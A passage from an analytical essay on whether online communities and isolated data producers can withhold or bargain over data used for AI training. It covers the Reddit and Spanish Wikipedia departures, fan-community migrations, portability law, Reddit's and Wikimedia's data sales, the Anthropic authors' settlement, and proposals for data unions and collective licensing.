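Only about 9% of the people who tried another site moved to it in this sense. The matching missed anyone who chose a new name, and the researchers could establish only that at least 60% of the matches were correct. But only a small share of Reddit's users can have left. The most popular destination, Voat, had about 88,000 active users over the period studied. Even if all of them had come from Reddit, they would have been about 0.5% of its 16.9 million users. The volume of posts and comments on Reddit hardly changed.

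Dual citizens and tourists had been more active on Reddit beforehand than migrants. Newell and colleagues suggest that these more active users may have had more social capital there and been reluctant to cut their ties. This is some of the best behavioral evidence for Li and colleagues' premise about social cost, although heavy users may simply have liked Reddit more. The app users of 2023 fit this pattern. Their comments fell by less than their numbers, so the people who left had probably been writing less than average. If the most prolific members are the last to go, a partial departure removes a smaller share of the data than of the members.

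People also disagreed about where to go. Voat attracted those who thought Reddit censored too much, some Snapzu users liked that site's strict posting rules, and Hubski members valued its discussions. Users who agree that a platform has treated them badly may still want different replacements, which leaves each small site with too few of them.

The most common reason people gave for preferring Reddit was content they couldn't find elsewhere, especially on niche subjects. A new site needs only a modest number of users to have a lively world news page, but it may have nobody who knows about antique looms. Niche writing would also be the hardest for an AI firm to replace. If nearly all the members of a small specialist forum moved, they could take something valuable with them, but a member who moves alone will probably have to keep visiting Reddit.

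Reddit's bans forced some communities to move. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) studied Voat after Reddit banned four subreddits, including FatPeopleHate, which was known for hateful posts, and GreatAwakening, a forum for a conspiracy theory. He found that people's talk about migrating was only loosely related to their activity on the new site. The Voat community related to FatPeopleHate had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. Over the same period, the share that discussed moving between the sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, so it would have been a misleading measure of the migration.

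Software was also bad at recognizing talk of migration. Ahmed's strictest search missed most of the messages about moving, and only about a fifth of those it picked out were on that subject, so he relied on a human reader's judgments of 609 messages. An organizer who counts posts saying "let's all leave" would have similar trouble predicting how many people will go. Ahmed didn't match individual accounts, so the new activity doesn't show how many people had come from Reddit. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) estimated that number for two of the communities. By Ahmed's account, it found that both had partly moved and that GreatAwakening's members were more likely to re-establish their old connections.

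A community can move together more easily when its forum is banned than when it leaves voluntarily, because nobody has to leave friends behind on the old forum. Moving to a rival company's site leaves the community dependent on that company, and such sites can close, as the Reddit rival Voat did in December 2020.

### The Spanish Wikipedia's departure

In February 2002, most of the regular contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia left and started their own encyclopedia, Enciclopedia Libre. Wikipedia then belonged to Bomis, a company owned by its co-founder Jimmy Wales. Larry Sanger, whom Bomis paid to run the project, had written that the company "might well start selling ads on Wikipedia" within months, partly to pay his salary. The contributors were unpaid and didn't want a business to profit from their work. People now make the same objection to AI firms.

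In *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011), Edgar Enyedy, who led the departure, told the researcher Nathaniel Tkacz that advertising was only the last of several grievances. The Spanish site ran on outdated software with an English interface, its contributors had no access to the servers, and Enyedy resented being told to translate articles from English.

Several things helped them move together. Only 20 to 25 people worked on the site every day, and about 30 more came once or twice a week, so a few emails could reach most of the community. Wikipedia's license allowed anyone to copy and reuse the articles, including those with many authors. One contributor worked at the University of Seville and arranged for it to host the new site. Enyedy also made the main decisions himself, because he feared the anger would fade during a long debate. Organizers of Mechanical Turk workers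 later had similar trouble with stalled campaigns.

The contributors had a legal right to copy the encyclopedia, but copying it was difficult. According to Enyedy, Bomis never updated the downloadable database, and the instructions for using it were incomprehensible. Enyedy spent a week getting the software to work, and then the contributors copied their articles across one at a time. They could do this because the encyclopedia was still small, with little more than 20,000 articles across all its language editions.

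The Spanish Wikipedia lost almost its whole community and stalled for at least a year, but it overtook Enciclopedia Libre within about two years because newcomers found Wikipedia first. By 2011, Wikipedia had almost 700,000 articles and Enciclopedia Libre about 45,000. Nearly all of Enciclopedia Libre's members had also joined Wikipedia. The encyclopedia entry *Enciclopedia Libre Universal en Español* now lists the project as inactive, with one active user in September 2023.

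Enyedy says the new site was never meant to last and was "merely a form of pressure". Wikipedia later committed to having no advertising, moved to a .org address and came under a nonprofit foundation, as he had wanted. Wales and Sanger disagree about whether the departure caused these changes. *In the news* (2011), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, quotes Wales as saying that it "did not provoke any changes of any kind" because he had always refused to have advertisements. Sanger denied that Wales had always been opposed, and thought the departure might have "finally tipped the scales" against advertising.

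All three men had a stake in the answer, because Enyedy had led the departure and Wales and Sanger were arguing over which of them had wanted advertising. Enyedy says he asked Wales for a public promise before leaving and that it came only afterwards, which makes it plausible that the departure had some influence. Other language editions could have followed the Spanish one, and a young project that depended on volunteers faced a greater threat from that than Reddit did from its app users in 2023.

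### How fan communities scatter

Fans who write stories about existing characters have moved their communities many times since the early 1990s, from Usenet discussion groups to email lists, LiveJournal and Tumblr. Fiesler and Dym interviewed 28 of these fans, then surveyed 1,886 people who had been involved for at least ten years, asking what problems they had encountered when moving.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
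|---|---|
| **People lost track of each other** | 80% |
| **The community lost members** | 64% |
| **Content disappeared** | 60% |
| **Norms or values changed** | 58% |
| **Fitting into a new community was hard** | 57% |
| **Learning the new platform was hard** | 43% |

The true losses may be worse, because people who gave up on fandom after a move were less likely to see the survey, though one respondent had left after failing to learn how to use Tumblr. But respondents reported problems they had met at some point over many years, so the percentages don't show how often a single move goes wrong.

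Communities often broke up because their members left at different times or went to different places. One interviewee's friends each refused to move until everyone else did, which the interviewee called a "game of static chicken". As members left, the rest had less and less reason to stay. One former Usenet user compared the declining network to a shopping mall that stays open while its shops close.

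People often stayed on a platform despite their grievances. LiveJournal's most unpopular policy changes came mostly in 2007, when it deleted some fans' journals without notice, but survey respondents didn't begin leaving in large numbers until 2010 or 2011. By then, they could talk on Tumblr and store their stories in Archive of Our Own, a nonprofit site that fans had built for themselves. Of more than 1,500 respondents who had used the archive, only three had stopped. Tumblr was much less popular, and several respondents said they hated it but stayed because their friends were there or they knew of nothing better. Some artists who considered leaving Meta in 2026 had a similar problem because their customers were still on Instagram.

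### Cross-posting and importing

Two of Li and colleagues' remedies, importing old posts and posting to both sites at once, come from Fiesler and Dym's work. Dreamwidth, a journal site that many fans joined after the trouble at LiveJournal, offered both. About 60% of the respondents who started using Dreamwidth imported their LiveJournal content. The site could also import a user's LiveJournal friends list and connect her to any friends who had the same usernames on Dreamwidth. Among LiveJournal users who started using another journal site, 20% had content on both. In the earlier strike model, tools that reduced a person's social loss from 8 to 2 would lower her participation threshold from 75% to 50%.

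Cross-posting still gives the old platform every post, so it doesn't work as a way to withhold data. Fiesler and Dym found that many Dreamwidth users kept cross-posting to LiveJournal for a long time while rarely or never visiting it. Permanent cross-posting keeps friends together but puts no pressure on the old platform. Cross-posting is more useful as a temporary measure during a move, with an agreed end date.

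A group that leaves a platform can still post links there. Archive of Our Own, for example, helps its users put a formatted link to a story on Tumblr, while the story itself stays in the archive. A gardening forum's members could similarly post a title and a link on the old site and write their advice on the new one. Their friends would know where to find them, and the old platform would get very little worth selling. However, it might restrict such links if many people used them.

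Importing friends also has risks. A tool that helps one member find all her old friends may expose a friend who moved to avoid being found. Many fans use different names on different sites and don't want relatives or employers to connect those names. Fiesler and Dym therefore recommend giving people complete control over any link between accounts.

### What portability law covers

The old platform has little reason to help people leave, so Li and colleagues also want laws that support data portability. Several such laws exist in 2026, but they give rights mainly to individuals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law both let people obtain personal data a company holds about them and take it elsewhere. Li and colleagues say these laws should cover more kinds of data, such as crowdsourced sets of image labels.

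The EU's Digital Markets Act adds a stronger right against companies that regulators have designated as "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Under Article 6(9), users can have their data transferred continuously and can authorize another company or organization to collect it. The European Commission and European Data Protection Board (2025) published draft guidelines on how the act fits with the GDPR. In May 2026, the Commission expected to finish them by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

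Utah's law covers more of a person's relationships. Since July 1, 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) has required social media companies to give users in the state their "social graph" on request. This includes their connections, posts, and comments on other people's posts, as well as other people's public replies to theirs. Companies must also let users share data between services as they post, which could make cross-posting possible even if the old platform opposes it.

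The definition will include other people's replies for only a year. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) remove them on July 1, 2027, and require other users' consent before their data can move as part of someone else's social graph. Under the amended act, no company has to accept incoming data.

Suppose a Utah woman asks a forum how to repair a loom and 12 people answer. In late 2026, she can take the whole public discussion with her. A year later, she will be entitled only to her question and her own comments, because the answers will belong to other people's records. If nine of the 12 also move and import their comments, a new site might be able to reconstruct most of the discussion, missing three people's answers. The change protects people who never agreed to move, but it makes a forum's shared knowledge harder to transfer.

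None of these laws entitles a group to a copy of what its members made together, such as a subreddit with its discussions, rules and member list, or an article that 50 editors have rewritten. Utah's act also excludes services for collaborating on documents, which might include some wikis. An open license, however, lets a group copy joint work without asking each co-author, as the Spanish contributors did with entire articles in 2002 and Wikipedia's editors could do today.

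### Scraping the new site

Moving together can preserve a community's ties, but it doesn't keep the community's writing away from AI firms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AI firms may be able to scrape anything people publish on the web, even without the producers' consent. If the loom repairers leave Reddit for a public site of their own, a firm can still collect their new posts.

Leaving a platform as a group could even save an AI firm money. Reddit charges for its data, and Waltenberger and colleagues report deals worth more than $200 million over about three years. A small volunteer-run forum may have no lawyers to negotiate a similar deal and no engineers to keep scrapers out. Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, was one of the main destinations for users leaving Reddit in 2023. Its active users rose from about 1,400 in June to 69,000 in July, then fell to around 32,000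 in the following months. Those who moved stopped adding posts to Reddit, but where their new posts are publicly readable, a firm may be able to get them without paying anyone.

Open licenses make the problem worse, because terms that make it easy for a community to leave with its work also make it hard to stop others from taking that work. The license that let the Spanish contributors copy Wikipedia also let people copy their new articles back, and some contributors did this themselves.

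Leaving as a group therefore works better against a platform than against an AI firm. It suits people who object to Reddit's management, or to Reddit keeping the money from their posts. It does much less for people who object to AI training itself, unless the new site can restrict access. A community that runs its own site can at least decide whether to try restricting it. One fan valued Archive of Our Own because "the servers would belong to us", so nobody could sell the site without the fans' agreement.

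Requiring people to log in would make scraping harder, and a private group that admits only people its members know would make it harder still. But a closed site loses readers and newcomers. Someone with a broken dishwasher won't find a repair forum that search engines can't index, and some of the people who now answer questions there first came for help with their own.

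## Who negotiates with the AI firms

A forum that puts its posts behind a login can sell access to them, but an AI firm won't sign separate contracts with thousands of members. It needs one organization that can promise access to all the posts. The representatives whom Stack Exchange's strikers elected in 2023 could promise only that volunteers would go back to work, because they had no right to sell other people's answers. Often only the platform can sign such a deal, because it stores the posts and its terms of service usually let it license them.

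### Who receives the money

*The Economics of AI Training Data* lists 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025 and states that seven pay the original creators and 17 don't. Its table also shows that leaving creators out is common, but it has a "no" for only nine deals. Eight have a "yes", and the other seven are unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. One of those seven is Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, which is hardly a data deal.

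A larger collection of deals supports this. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. The disclosed payments came to about $677 million. The researchers could find the actual revenue for only one of the six sharing deals, and it was $2,500. Most deals don't disclose a price, so some creators may be doing better than these figures suggest.

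The creators who receive money are mostly authors, musicians, video makers and hired experts. Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 per book, which the publisher splits equally with the author. AI firms have paid independent musicians €0.30 to €2 per track and video makers $1 to $4 per minute. Many of these people work alone, but each produces separate items with a known owner, which a buyer can count and pay for. Owning identifiable work has earned creators more in these deals than belonging to a community, and none of the eight deals pays anyone for forum posts or product reviews.

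Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde are another kind of exception. They receive 25% of the revenue from the newspaper's deals with AI firms, a share that *The Economics of AI Training Data* attributes to their union's leverage. They bargained with their employer, rather than with OpenAI, over money the newspaper was going to receive, and it needed them to write the next day's edition. Reddit's moderators also do work that their platform needs every day, so they could in principle ask for a share in the same way. But they have no union with a legal right to negotiate, and in 2023 Reddit threatened to replace them.

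### How Reddit sells its users' posts

After its $60-million-a-year deal with Google, Reddit made a similar one with OpenAI in 2024. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes data licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% from a year earlier but only about 5% of the company's total revenue. Reddit's shares had fallen 21% after it released its second-quarter results without announcing the new licensing deals investors had hoped for, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026).

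An AI firm has little reason to pay for posts that it can collect for free, so Reddit has been ending the free ways to collect them. On September 30, 2026, it announced that on November 13 it would stop supporting RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in a separate reading program. Its stated reason was that scrapers now used the feeds on a large scale, according to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026). Reddit also plans to end public access to its API in March 2027. Firms that already have contracts will keep their access, according to the headline of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

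In October, Reddit announced that people would have to log in to see much of the site. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wanted to limit scraping, but he also expected logged-in users to spend more time on the site and be easier to target with advertisements. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for without logging in.

These changes let Reddit withhold new posts from an AI firm without asking anybody to stop writing, so, unlike its users, it has no participation threshold to reach. Constantin reports that in July 2026 Reddit was weighing whether to cut Google off from its content. This would have been a data strike by the platform, using data its users had produced.

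Users bear some of the burden. One moderator objected that RSS was "the only way" to find out about posts in certain subreddits. Reddit offered moderators a way to receive alerts through Discord but told everyone else there was no replacement. The announcements don't offer users a share of the licensing money or a say in which firms may buy.

### Wikimedia's paid service

The Wikimedia Foundation has much less to sell. Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write and release it under a license that lets anyone reuse it for free, as long as they give credit and release adapted versions on the same terms. The Foundation therefore can't charge AI firms for permission to copy the articles.

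The Wikimedia Foundation gives its content away but charges companies for convenient access to it through Wikimedia Enterprise. The service, launched in 2021, supplies large amounts of data quickly and in easy-to-use formats. The Foundation's chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, has defended it by saying that scraping is destroying Wikimedia's infrastructure and that "our content is always free to use, but our infrastructure is not". The Foundation can't charge much more than it would cost a firm to download and process the free copies itself. The service earned $8.3 million in its last fiscal year, about a sixth of what Reddit earned outside advertising in a single quarter.

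The interview with Meehan appears in *Wikipedia Turned on its Volunteers. Now it's Coming for its Workers*, a blog post by Quips (2026). Quips argues that the Foundation is selling privileged access to work it doesn't own. He writes that the volunteers agreed to share their writing with people who would share in return, but that AI firms often give no credit and don't release what they make under the same license. He wants volunteers to consider withholding their labor or taking the encyclopedia elsewhere.

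Meehan's defense answers part of this. The service gives companies no articles that they couldn't get anyway, and their payments cover costs that donors would otherwise bear. Quips also assumes that a chatbot's answer counts as an adaptation of the articles behind it, which is legally unsettled. If it doesn't, the license doesn't require the firm to share that answer. But his complaint about representation stands even if he is wrong about the law, because the Foundation negotiates with the firms and the copyright owners take no part. The owners might care more about credit than about server costs, but the Foundation would have trouble insisting on credit because a customer who disliked the condition could go back to the free copies.

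### Four ways to represent strangers

People who don't want a platform to negotiate for them need another organization that can. Four kinds could represent people who will never meet.

| | How people join | What it can withhold | How it divides money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data union** | They choose to, and authorize it to negotiate | Data that members still control | Usually as direct payments to members |
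| **Data cooperative** | They choose to, and become co-owners | The data that members have pooled | As members decide, sometimes as services instead of cash |
| **Collective license** | They choose to, or a law includes them | Permission to use copyrighted works | By measured or estimated use |
| **Class action** | Automatically, unless they opt out | Nothing, but it can threaten damages | Under a plan that a court approves |

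According to *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025), a data union tries to get better terms from an outside company, such as payment or stronger privacy, while a data cooperative is mainly a way for members to govern their own data, usually with one vote each. Members of a cooperative keep ownership of their personal data, and the cooperative manages the pooled data and enforces the rules they have agreed on.

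This difference affects how each could hold a strike. A data union has to persuade its members to stop supplying data, and each may be tempted to continue. A cooperative that holds the data can refuse a buyer itself, so its members have to act only once, when they join. That suits isolated producers, who might fill in a form but would not follow a campaign. The refusal has little effect, however, if the company that first collected the records still has them. For example, a cooperative of people who exported their search histories from Google could withhold the data from other AI firms but not from Google.

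Collective licenses are already common in music. A songwriter joins a society such as ASCAP in the United States, which sells each radio station one license for all its members' songs and pays members according to how often stations play them. The society has leverage because a station that plays the songs without a license breaks the law. Some Nordic countries extend certain collective licenses to people who never joined, unless they opt out. A society licensing work for AI training would have trouble dividing the money because, unlike radio plays, each book's contribution to a language model's sentences isn't recorded. The society might have to pay by the number of works or words, which would reward people for writing a lot.

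### The Anthropic authors' settlement

A class action has produced the largest known payment to people whose work an AI firm used. In 2024, the writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Another judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reported that the second judge rejected objections that the sum was too small and that the lawyers were receiving too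 much.

The case automatically covered everyone with rights in a listed book unless they opted out by February 9, 2026. To receive money, they had to file a claim by March 30. Authors or publishers claimed about 91% of the books. A voluntary union of writers who had never met would struggle to recruit on that scale.

Dividing the money took more work, because an author and a publisher may both have rights in the same book. Each could propose a split. If they can't agree, a neutral court-appointed official can decide, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The administrator planned to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of November 23.

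Several features of copyright made such a settlement possible. Under US law, an author who registered a book in time can claim at least $750 for an infringement without proving a financial loss, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, the possible total runs from about $360 million to more than $72 billion, a serious risk for any company. Registration also creates a public record of who owns what, and one act of copying raised much the same legal question for every book.

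CAPTCHA solvers have no copyright in their answers, because retyping a distorted word or clicking on pictures of buses doesn't produce original writing. Product reviewers are slightly better off. A review of a few sentences can have copyright protection, but anyone can repeat the facts in it, such as that a kettle leaks. Hardly any reviewers register their work, and they normally give the site a license when they post. An AI firm that buys reviews from the site hasn't pirated them. The people who sued over reCAPTCHA and Yelp had no copyright claim to make, so they relied on consumer and labor law, and they lost.

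Despite its size, the settlement gives authors little new power to limit how AI firms use their future books. It compensated them for the way Anthropic obtained the books. If other courts follow Alsup's reasoning, a firm can buy one copy of each book and train on it without negotiating with anyone. At $20 a copy, the 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million.

### The case for bargaining over information

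Hanlin Li and Nicholas Vincent, two of the researchers who distinguished isolated from connected producers, have since proposed a broader remedy. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information should negotiate with AI firms through organizations they trust, and that online communities and ordinary consumers should do the same with the data they generate.

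The argument starts from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero, even if producing it was expensive. Societies have dealt with this through copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopolies. The difficulty of extracting useful insights from a mass of text also helped producers. AI removes much of that difficulty. Anyone can now get more out of public information, but the people with the most capital are best placed to act on what they learn. Producers then have less reason to publish. Some will stop writing, others will keep what they know secret, and AI models will eventually run short of fresh, honest information.

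Information is usually either private or open to everyone. Vincent and colleagues want a third option, in which representatives of a large group hold its information and release it on agreed terms. The terms could cover payment, allowed uses and what the firm has to report. The group could also hold back some data to test AI systems on material they weren't trained on.

They think regulation alone wouldn't do this, because AI firms have political influence and governments would have to coordinate across borders. Freely available AI models wouldn't do it either, since the best models may stay closed and using any model profitably takes capital. They take the reasoning much further, to a "capital singularity" in which a few investors, or even one, control most of the economy. That outcome is speculative, but the case for bargaining doesn't depend on it, because forum members who are tired of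 working for nothing already have a reason to negotiate.

They regard the legal obstacles as perhaps the most fundamental. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices. In the United States, an exemption lets employees form unions, but it doesn't clearly cover people who sell their work independently. In the earlier example, 1,000 phone reviewers bargained jointly and raised their pay about 100-fold. A competition authority could see that as justice for reviewers or as a cartel. Producers who can't tell which view it will take may decide not to organize.

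Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators for a safe harbor, a rule stating that joint bargaining of this kind doesn't break antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice could issue one in the United States, and authorities in Canada and the European Union could do the same. The proposal leaves out key details, such as how large a group may become and whether it may punish members who sell separately. Guidance from the two US agencies also wouldn't bind the courts, so an AI firm could still sue. In a footnote, Vincent and colleagues concede that collective action could create a "labor cartel" that harms the market.

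The American songwriters' societies ASCAP and BMI are a partial precedent. They set prices on behalf of huge numbers of competing writers. They have operated under antitrust settlements with the Justice Department since 1941, and a court can set a fair fee when a society and a customer disagree. A data union might accept similar supervision in return for permission to bargain. It would then lose some freedom to hold out for a high price, but few data unions are close to having the bargaining power to do that.

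### Unions built around a task

Jia and colleagues take a more technical approach. They blame three faults for creators' poor returns: data loses the record of who made it, scattered creators face a few large buyers, and buyers often pay a fixed sum before anybody knows what the data is worth. In their proposal, people wouldn't have to find each other, because software would group them:

1. An AI developer describes what it wants a model to do.
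2. A matching system trains small models on samples from many sources and uses the results to predict which combination of data would help the full-sized model most.
3. The people who supplied that combination form a temporary data union and sell their data together, perhaps at an auction.
4. The union divides the price according to how much each person's data contributed, and a record attached to the data tracks its later use.

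Jia and colleagues suggest dividing the payment using methods such as the Shapley value, which averages what a person's data adds over every order in which the developer could have received everyone's data. Suppose two people have identical data worth 60 to the developer, and a third has different data worth another 30. Each of the two identical sets adds 60 if it arrives before the other and nothing if it arrives after, so it adds 30 on average. The third set always adds 30. Each person therefore receives 30, for a total of 90.

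The method divides the money fairly once there is a deal, but it doesn't force the developer to make one. The developer needs only one of the identical sets and could buy it from whichever owner asks for less. Jia and colleagues suggest that a union could set a minimum standard for its members' combined data, and that data that looks redundant on its own may be useful in a varied collection. They admit that they haven't solved the problem of falling prices for easily replaced data, which is the main problem phone reviewers face.

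The proposal also includes no working system. Nobody knows whether tests on small models can predict the value of millions of datasets at a reasonable cost, or how to stop people from producing data that scores well in the tests but is otherwise useless. If it worked, the scheme would help isolated producers find partners, as friends and forums do for people in communities. But a group newly assembled by software would have no shared history, and its members would have little reason to turn down a bad offer together.

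### Objections to collective bargaining over data

People can free-ride on a data union as they can on a strike, and non-members can also undercut it by selling similar data for less. Automatic membership addresses both problems, which is one reason class actions and extended collective licenses look promising for large, scattered groups. But a court or legislature has to provide automatic membership, and neither will do so for people who have no legal claim.

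A union also has little to sell if AI firms can scrape its members' data anyway. Vincent and colleagues advise producers to publish and license information, as far as they can, in ways that stop firms from bypassing negotiation. Reddit's logins work the same way. Restricting access is workable for people whose data is private or whose readers will put up with a login, but it suits Wikipedia poorly because Wikipedia exists so that anyone can read it.

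Even a successful deal may pay each person very little. Reddit's revenue from sources other than advertising is $48 million a quarter. If it gave all of that to its users, they would receive $192 million a year, or about $1.50 for each of its 130 million daily users. Divided among its more than 27 billion posts and comments, the same sum is about 0.7 cents apiece, so someone who had written 1,000 of them would get $7. Many users would not fill in a payment form for amounts this small.

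The best reply to the objection that individual payments would be small is that groups can also negotiate for things other than money. Vincent and colleagues include limits on use and reporting requirements among the possible terms, and Stack Exchange's contributors cared about credit and an open archive. A group can also spend the money together. Reddit's $192 million would pay for many of the moderation tools its volunteers have wanted since 2015. But people who solve CAPTCHAs or review products on a shopping site have no common project to fund, so the objection is more serious for them.

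Representatives may come to serve their own interests. Reddit and the Wikimedia Foundation make deals that depend on volunteers' work while disagreeing with many of those volunteers. Data cooperatives are supposed to prevent this through voting and a duty to act in members' best interests, but Mendonça and colleagues list keeping members engaged as a main difficulty. A person who receives $1.50 a year is unlikely to read the accounts or vote out the board. Members of a connected community are better at monitoring their representatives. Wikipedia's editors noticed the loss of a six-person team and soon had hundreds of signatures on a petition. Members of a data union who have never met might not hear about a bad deal.

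Charging for data could also strengthen the largest AI firms, which is the opposite of what Vincent and colleagues want. Google can afford $60 million a year for Reddit's posts, but a new company probably can't. Vincent and colleagues recommend that small developers look for high-quality data suited to their business and build relationships with particular data organizations. They also suggest licenses that let everyone except the market leaders use a shared collection freely. This would protect small developers if somebody could define a market leader and stop such firms from getting the collection through a third party.

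The harm to open knowledge is harder to avoid. A student who can no longer search an archive is worse off, even if Google is too. That holds even if Vincent and colleagues are right that fully public information gives the most power to those with the capital to exploit it. When Stack Exchange restricted its data, contributors objected because researchers would lose access. A license that excluded only large firms would be a reasonable compromise for a new project. Wikipedia's license has no such exclusion, and the Foundation can't add one because it doesn't own the articles.

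### Routes for isolated producers and for communities

| Route | Isolated producers | Connected communities |
|---|---|---|
| **A share of the platform's deal** | Little chance, since they can't organize to demand it | Possible if the platform depends on their daily work |
| **Data union** | Hard to recruit for, but private records give it something to withhold | Easier to recruit for, but scrapers may already have the posts |
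| **Data cooperative** | Members join once and needn't coordinate again | Members could own the site where they write |
| **Collective license** | Suits authors and musicians, not CAPTCHA solvers | Difficult if many people wrote each page or an open license covers it |
| **Class action** | Needs no contact among members, but does need a legal claim | Ties help little, and terms of service or open licenses may defeat the claim |

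Isolated producers do best where the law or an institution groups them automatically. Book authors had that advantage, and so do songwriters in countries with extended licenses. A shopper who wants a share of the value of her purchase history has no similar route today. Her most natural option would be a data cooperative, because she could join in ten minutes and controls records that outsiders can't scrape. But the cooperative would have to recruit many people like her, and the shop would keep its own copy of her records.

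Communities are more likely to succeed in bargaining with their platform than with an AI firm. Le Monde's journalists did so successfully, and Stack Exchange's volunteers won concessions on matters other than pay. A community that owns its site can negotiate with AI firms itself. The fans who built Archive of Our Own, for example, control its servers through a nonprofit, but the writers keep the rights to their stories and would each have to agree before anyone could license them. A community starting a new site could get this permission in advance by asking members, when they join, to let an elected board license their future posts to AI firms.
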